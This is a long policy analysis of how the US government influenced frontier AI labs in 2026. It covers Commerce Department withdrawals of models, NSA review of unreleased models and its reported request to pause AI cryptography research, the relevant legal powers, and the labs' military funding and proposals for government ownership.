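Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and the companies were developing secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

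The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a lab that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

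*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article, which was about the NSA's concern over encryption research, also reported that "the administration" had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

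VandeHei did not name the rejected models or his sources. He also did not say the NSA rejected them, so the agency may only have advised. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were publicly withdrawn. "Rejected" is harder to explain that way, because nothing in the public record shows the government turning down a model before release. If "rejected" is accurate, at least one lab has probably finished a model, submitted it for review, and shelved or changed it without telling the public why.

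### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in his Lawfare article that all this amounts to a licensing system. He had already made the argument at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now decide what standards a leading model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No statute or single step created such a system, but after the order to Anthropic, any lab that receives a government request knows what could happen if it refuses.

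*What Should Be Done*, a 26 June 2026 paper from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made much the same argument. Its author had predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the order, and now cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

Conner worries most about abuse. An administration that can choose trusted partners in secret could give an advanced model to one party's campaign and deny it to the other's, or delay a company's launch to help a competitor. But he accepts that the order against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

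The GPT-5.6 case supports him better than the Anthropic case does. Commerce used a legal power against Anthropic once, stating that it would apply "until further notice", and then gave it up. OpenAI delayed its launch without any published legal order, and an effective licensing system would look the same from outside. But two episodes two weeks apart aren't enough to show that such a system exists, and the evidence for what came later is mostly VandeHei's article.

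### The case for ordinary regulation

There is a good argument that these events were ordinary product regulation by civilian agencies. The Commerce Department has restricted exports of commercial technology for decades without turning the makers of machine tools and encryption software into military sites. The events in June followed roughly the same sequence as a safety agency's recall of a car: one company reported a flaw in another company's product, officials had the product withdrawn, the maker fixed it, and a civilian laboratory tested the fix.

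Government testing before release was not new either. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to models since 2024. Kevin Frazier and a co-author described the vetting section of the draft executive order as "conspicuously hands-off", because it only let developers ask whether their models qualified. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the disclaimer rules out a licensing agency for AI, while the new benchmark provides a basis for proper regulation later.

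Secrecy weakens this argument. A car maker can read the safety standard before it builds the car, and can appeal against a recall. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by two University of Surrey academics (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy.

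However, poor regulation can still be civilian. Governments license medicines and nuclear power stations without putting them under military control. Conner may well be right that labs now need permission to release their leading models. That would raise the score for control of the weights, but it would not show that a military body grants the permission.

### Which powers the state used

Commerce decided who could have access to the two models, including inside Anthropic, though it took no copy of either. From 12 to 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully work with its two newest products without a license from Commerce. AI labs rely heavily on foreign researchers, so a longer ban could also have disrupted the development of later models.

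The state also controlled which organisations outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5. After 26 June, they could use it if Lutnick had put them on his list. The order gave the government no new right of its own to use the model, and parts of the NSA also lost access that month.

Anthropic kept the power to alter the model. It trained the new classifier itself, and adding a classifier does not change a model's weights. Officials influenced the product by making its return depend on a fix that satisfied them, but Anthropic's engineers decided how to make that fix.

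The state used release authority more fully than any other power. Lutnick could stop the release, choose which customers got Mythos 5 back first, and decide when the public could have Fable 5 again. This control was still limited, because Anthropic had decided when to launch the models and its other models stayed on sale throughout.

This puts Anthropic at level 2 for control of the weights, since the state was able to compel it to halt the release of some models. The events of June fall well short of level 3 because the controls covered one underlying model and ended after 18 days.

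OpenAI scores 1 to 2. It agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and nobody knows whether it could have refused. The legal theory behind Lutnick's letter would apply just as well to OpenAI, which is a reason to lean towards 2.

### When the NSA supplies the judgement

Commerce is a civilian department, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Who made each decision therefore affects how military these scores are.

| Decision | Who made it | Civilian or military | Force |
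|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce | Civilian | Binding |
| Test the new safeguards | CAISI, part of Commerce | Civilian | Probably a condition of return |
| Delay GPT-5.6 | "The US government", no agency named | Unknown | A request |
| Set the threshold for covered models | The NSA's director | Military | Binding as a classification, but access is voluntary |
| Reject or pull back other models | "The administration", after review that may involve the NSA | Unknown | Unknown |

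In the one case with a clearly binding order, the public evidence points to civilians at every stage. Amazon complained, Lutnick signed the letters and CAISI did the testing. NSA experts may have advised Lutnick in private, but nothing published so far shows it.

The NSA has a bigger role under the executive order. VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models for dangerous abilities, and this expertise could give it more power than its formal position suggests. A commerce secretary who can't check a classified assessment will find it hard to overrule one. If civilian officials always followed the NSA's recommendations, the agency would in practice decide which models are released, regardless of who signed the letter.

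Military advice alone should not count as military control. The Pentagon has long reviewed applications for the Commerce Department's export licences, and other departments can argue against it. Similarly, an NSA assessment of an AI model should count as military control if civilian officials cannot reject it, or never do.

The purpose of a delay also matters. If the NSA delays a model because criminals could use it to break into hospitals, it is acting like a safety regulator. If it does so to give its own hackers a month's head start, it is directing a private company's product for intelligence purposes. The executive order calls for limits on how officials may use the models they receive, but the framework that should contain these limits is secret. VandeHei gives no reason for any particular delay.

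Anthropic's score of 2 therefore reflects control by the Commerce Department, a civilian body. Military control of its weights scores 1 to 2, but 1 is much better supported because the NSA's known access depends on the company's agreement. The score would rise to a clear 2 if there were a documented case of the NSA stopping a release over the objections of civilian officials.

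## The NSA's request to pause AI research on encryption

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA reportedly asked the leading American labs to stop a line of mathematical research. VandeHei, whose article also described the agency's review of unreleased models, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about their much faster than expected progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, wanted a say in what the labs' researchers studied and published, whereas Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a finished model.

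Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, is safe only as long as attackers can't work out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied to make a public key. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. Anyone who found one could read private messages and forge digital signatures. A software patch couldn't fix a flaw in the mathematics, so users would have to move to a system built on a different problem. Governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be too hard even for a future quantum computer.

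The NSA protects the American government's secrets and breaks foreign codes. A newly discovered weakness in encryption helps its code-breakers while it stays secret, but endangers American systems that use the same mathematics. The agency therefore has reasons both to warn people and to say very little.

### What officials and companies have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In its own press release that day, the NSA called this, together with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat" and told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The joint announcement, however, said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026)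 in *Feds*. Both statements can be true because replacing encryption takes years and has to begin before anyone can exploit the flaw. British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists, according to a report in The Register excerpted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

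The request to pause comes from press reports, and neither the companies nor the government mentioned it. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Three days later, Reuters named Google as well, citing two unnamed people, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

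| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Labs and officials begin private talks about the labs' progress | Axios, naming no sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source, Reuters |
| Mid-November | OpenAI's research chief tells staff to stop using its models on mathematics that could break encryption | The Information |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill | Unnamed sources, Reuters |
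| 30 November | Anthropic publishes papers on lattice cryptography | On the record |
| 2 December | Three US government bodies announce the discoveries, and eight technology companies back the NSA's advice | On the record |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports the NSA's request | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm their findings | On the record |
| 6 December | Reuters reports Google's pause and the rules the NSA is considering | Unnamed sources |

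The NSA probably made the request, because several news organisations reported it independently and none of the parties has denied it. It is less certain that all three companies paused the research. Reuters' sources say they did, but VandeHei found it unclear. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement and declined to say more, but Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work happens and "who sees what when".

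OpenAI may also have had its own reasons. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, reportedly warned staff in November that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Faisal's article doesn't mention the NSA in its account of Chen's instruction, so he may have been passing on the agency's request, acting on his own judgement, or both.

It is also unclear how serious the findings are. The Financial Times' sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects most websites. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common type of encryption) needs replacing. Both statements may be consistent with VandeHei's report that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

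### The rules the NSA is considering

The NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and the companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

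Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of what a formal rule would require. They reported their discoveries to the government before telling the public, and they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A rule would mainly prevent the labs from ending these practices.

The clearance requirement would be a much bigger change. The government has rarely demanded clearances for theoretical science. American clearances normally go only to citizens, and the labs employ mathematicians from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. The Commerce Department's June order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff for only two weeks, whereas a clearance rule could last indefinitely.

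### The papers Anthropic did publish

On 30 November, while its cryptography research was reportedly on hold, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. The main post-quantum standards rely on problems of this kind. Anthropic's results include a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems. The company said this had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure, which the standards use.

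Commentators quickly confused these papers with the undisclosed discoveries. Soghoian (2026) warned against this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the papers and the discoveries are unrelated.

The different treatment makes sense on security grounds. Nobody can run the lattice attack today, because it needs a far better quantum computer than anyone has built. Publishing it gives the designers of the new standards time to respond. The other weaknesses affect encryption that people are using now, and the details might help an attacker long before everyone has stopped using it.

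The papers are also the best public evidence of how far the restraint extends. Either the pause did not cover lattices, or it covered new research but not the publication of finished results. Either way, Anthropic could still publish important work on encryption the same week the NSA issued its warning. However, the company had first shown the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers. If officials raised no objection, the papers can't show what would have happened after one.

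### What the law can compel

No American law gives the NSA general power to control private research. Other agencies have several powers over private findings, but none fits this case well.

The government normally can't classify discoveries that a lab pays for itself, but the reported small team could change that. If the team worked under an NSA contract, or built on secrets the agency had shared, the government could classify what it produced. By cooperating, the labs would have given the government a power it didn't have over their original discoveries.

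The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private work. The patent office shows defence agencies any patent application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and wilfully breaking it is punishable by up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force. But the procedure starts with a patent application, and a lab that finds a weakness in RSA has little reason to file one, and American patents don't cover pure mathematics.

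Congress has gone furthest in restricting information about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing nuclear material is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 a federal court used the Act to stop The Progressive, a small magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its author had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material. Congress has never passed an equivalent law for cryptography.

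Export controls are the most flexible tool, and in June Commerce showed how quickly it can use them against one company. Its control list already covers tools for defeating encryption and the technology for developing them. But export controls exempt information that is already public and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons.

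A lab that voluntarily agrees to keep its findings secret can no longer easily claim this exemption for fundamental research. Its agreement could therefore make it easier for Commerce to order limits on sharing those findings, at least with foreigners.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, is often cited as a protection for open science. It says that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where it needs secrecy. However, the directive is a policy, not a statute. It deals with federally funded research, and it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which companies keep to themselves. It therefore offers little protection to work that a frontier lab pays for and doesn't plan to publish.

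The First Amendment would probably protect the labs better, because American courts are very reluctant to let officials block publication in advance. In 1999 the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won a ruling from a federal appeals panel that the licensing rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling so more judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and no higher court settled the question.

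All these powers concern disclosing or transferring information, and none clearly allows an official to forbid a company from merely working on a mathematical problem. If the press reports are right, the NSA's request achieved more than a government order easily could have.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had a similar problem in the late 1970s, when academics began publishing serious work on encryption. In 1977 one of its employees warned the organisers of a conference that some of the papers might violate arms export rules. The following year the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within two months, after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms export rules to block publication of private cryptography research was unconstitutional.

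The agency's legal options looked weak, so it tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up a study group, which recommended in 1981 that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent.

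Some researchers took part in the arrangement, others ignored it, and it gradually fell out of use. It may have worked better on companies than on professors. In 1989 Xerox showed the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, that described new ciphers. The agency objected, and Xerox held the paper back. An outside reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it on the internet.

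Like the 1980s arrangement, the 2026 request is apparently voluntary, but it goes further. The labs reportedly stopped doing the research, whereas the 1980s reviewers read finished papers. The terms of the current pause are also secret, while the study group published its terms and Davida's objections to them. And the NSA now has to persuade only a few companies, all of which want the government's goodwill, rather than academics at many universities who could ignore it with little consequence.

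### Commercial secrecy, voluntary pauses and legal orders

A lab keeps commercial secrets by its own choice, without state involvement, and can publish them whenever it thinks the benefits outweigh the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have kept some of the techniques behind their discoveries from competitors even if the NSA had never made its request.

A lab that voluntarily pauses research at the state's request keeps the legal right to continue, but it takes officials' wishes into account and may face consequences for ignoring them. As Soghoian understands it, people who know about the discoveries are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who speaks out loses access to further information about the biggest event in their field. That could keep a cryptographer quiet, but it isn't a criminal penalty.

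A lab under a legal order must comply or face fines, prosecution or the loss of a licence, but it can challenge the order in court. A lab that receives only a request has no order to challenge, so if it complies, it may end up with less protection than a lab under an order.

The best way to distinguish these restraints is to ask what would happen if the lab changed its mind. For the encryption pause, nobody outside knows. After the events of February and June, Anthropic had reason to think a refusal would have consequences, and it was still in court against the Pentagon in October, when it reportedly stopped the research. A company in that position might agree to almost any reasonable request from an intelligence agency. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon before, so it may have thought this request was justified.

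### The arguments over restriction

The first argument for restriction is that delaying a discovery gives defenders more time to replace current encryption, which is a slow process. President Trump's June 2026 order on post-quantum cryptography gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027. Until the switch is complete, a published shortcut for breaking current encryption could expose bank transfers, medical records and software updates all at once. A foreign government could also steal an unpublished shortcut from the lab, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China would do this.

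This argument depends on nobody else making the discovery in the meantime. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on with the research and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that other developers with equally good models could too. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The comparison is rough because the 90-day estimate is for general ability, and the American models presumably kept improving while the cryptography work was paused.

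Anthropic and OpenAI appear to share some of these doubts. In their joint statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is odd to endorse that view during a pause, and doing so may be as close as the companies could come to criticising the request in public.

Secrecy also makes it harder to defend against the weaknesses. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that encryption becomes trustworthy when many independent researchers try to break it. Castro's example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan. Today's system operators have to prepare for weaknesses in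 algorithms that nobody will name. NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, named no algorithms in its 3 December statement, and Soghoian complains that the NSA has been the more useful source of technical information.

Many cryptographers don't trust the NSA to play that part. Castro recalls that the agency secretly influenced an earlier NIST standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An agency that learned of every important weakness first could warn the public quickly, or first use the weakness against foreign targets for a while. In this case the NSA issued a warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. That counts in its favour, but it doesn't show what the agency would do with a discovery that only one lab knew about.

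A short delay in publishing the details seems justified. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret while others fix it, usually until a set deadline. The case for stopping the research is weaker, because defenders also need to know how bad the problem is. A permanent clearance system is even harder to justify, because it would exclude many of the people best able to help. None of the reports mentions an end date for the pause or an independent body that could lift it.

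### What the pause means for the scores

The NSA's request affects more than one indicator. Stopping research falls under chain-of-command authority, where it supports a score of at most 1 because the public evidence shows a request, not an order.

Anthropic and OpenAI score at least 1 for publication restrictions because, according to their own statement, they consulted officials about disclosure and withheld their methods. The score could be 2 if the companies needed the NSA's approval, but the lattice papers and the lack of any known order make 1 more likely. Google gets the same range of 1 to 2 on weaker evidence, since only unnamed sources say that it paused.

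This pressure reportedly came from a military agency, so even a fairly low score here is stronger evidence of militarisation than Anthropic's score of 2 for the Commerce Department's control of its weights.

A binding rule that gave the NSA a veto over papers on encryption would raise the score to a clear 2. So would a clearance requirement, if cleared researchers then needed official permission to publish work their company had funded. Letting the NSA read papers before publication would not be enough, because the lab could still publish them. If a lab resumed the work against the agency's wishes and suffered for it, that could also be evidence. The score would approach 3 only if the approval requirement extended well beyond encryption, for example to research on how to train new models.

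## Government money and ownership in AI labs

The labs that reportedly paused encryption research for the NSA get very little of their income from the military, whereas weapons and defence agencies supply most of the budget at Livermore and Lincoln Laboratory. If an agency can influence a lab without paying it much, the military's share of a lab's income may be a poor measure of how military the lab has become.

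### Military income as a share of revenue

The CDAO's four prototype contracts of July 2025 are each capped at $200 million and run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Each is therefore worth at most $100 million a year on average. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so OpenAI's contract could supply at most about 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

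The share was higher when OpenAI signed. In June 2025 the company put its annualized revenue at $10 billion, which makes the maximum share 1 per cent. The agreement was originally for one year, so if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in that time, the share would have been 2 per cent.

Few of the later awards have public prices. OpenAI's Cyber Command contract adds $3.5 million, which leaves the share at 0.2 per cent even if all of it falls in one year. The prices of ChatGPT Mil and the agreement for classified networks are unknown, but together they would have to bring in almost $5 billion a year to lift OpenAI to level 2, which begins at a tenth of revenue. The money publicly committed under the prototype and Cyber Command contracts is about $5.5 million, or roughly 0.01 per cent of revenue.

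| Company and date | Military income per year, at most | Revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $100 million | about $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $103.5 million, where prices are public | about $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | $100 million | about $4 billion, by press estimates | 2.5% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2024 revenue | $100 million | $350 billion | 0.03% |
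| SpaceX's AI business, 2025 | $100 million | $3.2 billion | 3% |

Google also has a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract, but even the whole contract would bring in less than 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. The prototype contract belongs to Google's government sales arm, Google Public Sector (Kelly, 2025), rather than to Google DeepMind.

The share in the table can fall even as a lab does more military work. OpenAI's fell by four fifths between June 2025 and November 2026 because its commercial revenue grew so fast. During that period, the company put models on classified networks, sent engineers to work inside the military and supplied a chatbot for the Pentagon's staff.

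### Dependence that revenue doesn't show

Anthropic's case shows that a lab can stand to lose far more than a contract is worth. The company estimated its 2026 losses at several billion dollars, many times what the Pentagon contract could have paid. Most of that money would have come from private firms, whose payments Anthropic records as commercial revenue.

A lab also relies on the state, or on companies that depend on the state, for things that never appear as income. Each can be measured, though not always from public documents.

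| What the lab needs | A possible measure | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Share rented from defence contractors, and the notice they must give | The Pentagon, through its contracts with the hosts |
| Chips | Share of next year's deliveries that officials could divert to other buyers | Commerce and the Pentagon |
| Power and permits | Planned megawatts that need a federal permit or federal land | Mostly civilian agencies |
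| Export licences | Share of revenue from foreign customers, and of researchers who are foreign nationals | Commerce |
| Loans | Share of borrowing that needs a government guarantee | Congress and civilian departments |

Rented computing power is probably the most serious of these for Anthropic. The company already rented from Amazon and Google when it agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until 2029, according to The Primer Desk (2026), an analysis of SpaceX's quarterly accounts. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. One month's rent under it is more than six times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost. All three hosts are defence contractors, so the ban on dealings with military suppliers that Lin blocked would have covered them all. A lab in that position could lose most of its computing power because of a Pentagon decision,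 even if it had no military income.

Export licences can also tie a company financially to the government. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China as a condition of getting licences. Since June 2026 labs have known that the Commerce Department may require a licence for foreign access to a model, and a future administration could ask for a similar payment in return for one.

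Loan guarantees are easy to miss because the government pays nothing unless the borrower defaults. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI infrastructure, and the company quickly disowned the idea after criticism. If the government had agreed, OpenAI might have come to depend on it for tens of billions of dollars in borrowing while receiving almost no revenue from it.

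A lab's need for government permits, power and export licences does not raise its score for funding dependence, because most large manufacturers need the same things and the agencies that grant them are mainly civilian. These dependencies still belong in a note beside the score, since a lab with several of them is less able to refuse a military request than one would expect from its revenue.

### xAI as a part of SpaceX

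SpaceX, a major defence contractor, has owned xAI since February 2026. No other frontier lab belongs to a major defence contractor. SpaceX went public in June, and its filings give outsiders much better figures than they have for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The US government supplied 20.9 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, down from 24.2 per cent in 2024 and 25.2 per cent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, so the government supplied about $3.9 billion. These figures include xAI and the social network X for the period before the merger. The government's share would probably be higher without them, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, attributes $3.2 billion of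 the 2025 total to the AI business. If all the federal money went to rockets and satellites, the government supplied about 25 per cent of that older business's revenue.

Not all of SpaceX's federal revenue is military. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) lists the main federal customers as NASA, the Department of War, the General Services Administration (the government's purchasing agency) and some intelligence agencies. NASA is a civilian agency, and SpaceX flew all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station in 2025. SpaceX also launched 11 of the year's 12 medium and heavy national security missions, and it sells Starshield, a version of its Starlink satellite network for national security customers. Military and intelligence agencies supplied at least a tenth of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 if they accounted for at least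 48 per cent of its federal revenue, which seems plausible but is a guess.

Federal agencies' share of SpaceX's revenue has probably fallen since 2025. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes $7.6 billion of that to the AI business, which was helped by renting out computing power. If federal agencies, including civilian ones, still paid about $1 billion a quarter, their 2025 average, their share would now be around 7 per cent. They may well be paying more, but they would have to pay about $1.5 billion a quarter to reach 10 per cent.

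SpaceX may now depend more on Anthropic than on the Pentagon. One unnamed customer supplied 19.5 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes that customer to be Anthropic. If so, Anthropic, which the Pentagon excludes as a supply-chain risk, provided about $1.5 billion in three months. Google was due to start paying SpaceX $920 million a month in October.

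The Pentagon contract could have supplied at most 3 per cent of the AI business's revenue in 2025, but that revenue includes X's advertising. Grok by itself probably earned less than $1 billion that year, in which case a contract paying the full $100 million would have made up more than a tenth of its revenue. The same lab can therefore fall on either side of the threshold depending on whether one counts Grok, the AI business or the whole of SpaceX. It is safest to give all three figures and say which one the score uses.

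### Whether the parent's dependence passes to the lab

A parent company's dependence on the military could affect its lab in two ways. The parent might pay for the lab's research with defence money, or officials might threaten the parent's contracts to get something from the lab.

There isn't much sign that SpaceX depends on government money to develop its AI. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while Starlink and its government version earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion, so some defence income probably helped cover the AI losses. But SpaceX's federal revenue for all of 2025, $3.9 billion, would cover less than three weeks of capital spending at the third quarter's rate of $19.6 billion a quarter. The stock market listing brought in $85.7 billion, and The Primer Desk counts $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so SpaceX could train the next version of Grok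 without Pentagon money.

The second is more of a concern. In the SpaceX filing, the company warns investors that the government can end contracts and bar suppliers from new ones. Launch contracts are a large part of the company's dealings with the government and Grok is a small part, so an executive who had to choose between a safeguard on Grok and the goodwill of the Space Force might give up the safeguard. Anthropic had no launch contracts at risk when it refused Hegseth's demand. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) also says the government business is hard to separate from Musk's personal relationship with the Trump administration.

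Companies can also put pressure on the government. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump suggested ending Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. Neither did so. The government had no good replacement for SpaceX, and it still depends on the company for most national security launches. SpaceX does not seem to fear its biggest customer, since it tells investors that it may put its own launches ahead of government ones to build data centres in orbit.

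Musk will hold about 85 per cent of the votes in SpaceX, according to Semafor. Any pressure on the lab would have to go through him, so the only change outsiders see might be in Grok's terms. SpaceX and seven other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard of lawful operational use. Most of the others have no launch business, so it is hard to tell from SpaceX's acceptance whether its rocket contracts played a part.

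### Proposals for public ownership

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (quoted in Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", and that Anthropic was not taking part.

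OpenAI's idea became more specific in July. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting each leading AI company give the government 5 per cent of its shares. Altman's stated purpose was to let Americans share in the gains from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby mentions other possible motives, including winning over Trump or the public and securing government contracts.

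A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic alone would be worth over $45 billion at the valuation of more than $900 billion in its planned stock market listing. The Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced government investments in companies since Trump's return to office, worth $26.7 billion in total.

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion fund that would hold half of the large AI companies for the public. The plan must cover more than the specialised labs, because half of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together would be worth far less than $7 trillion.

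In early October these were all still proposals. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a blog post critical of the proposals, describes the wealth fund as an idea under discussion as OpenAI and Anthropic approach their stock market listings. A listing would make a deal harder to keep secret, because a public company has to disclose large shareholders and any special rights they get.

### What a minority stake lets a government decide

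Shareholders normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to the company's basic rules, not on research projects or model releases. A holder of 5 per cent can influence a close vote, but at SpaceX, where Musk has 85 per cent, it couldn't win any vote without him.

The government's stake in Intel is the nearest American precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already won. About a third of the money came from a programme for making secure chips for defence. Intel described the stake as passive. The government gets no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board except in limited cases, as OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported. One exception lets the Commerce Department oppose moves that would stop Intel from meeting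 the deal's terms, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A passive stake can still affect strategy. The government also got a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal* explains that the government can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its chip factories falls below 51 per cent. Selling the factories would therefore let the government dilute Intel's other shareholders, which gives the board a reason not to sell. Intel warned in a filing that the arrangement reduces other shareholders' governance rights and may limit future deals, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

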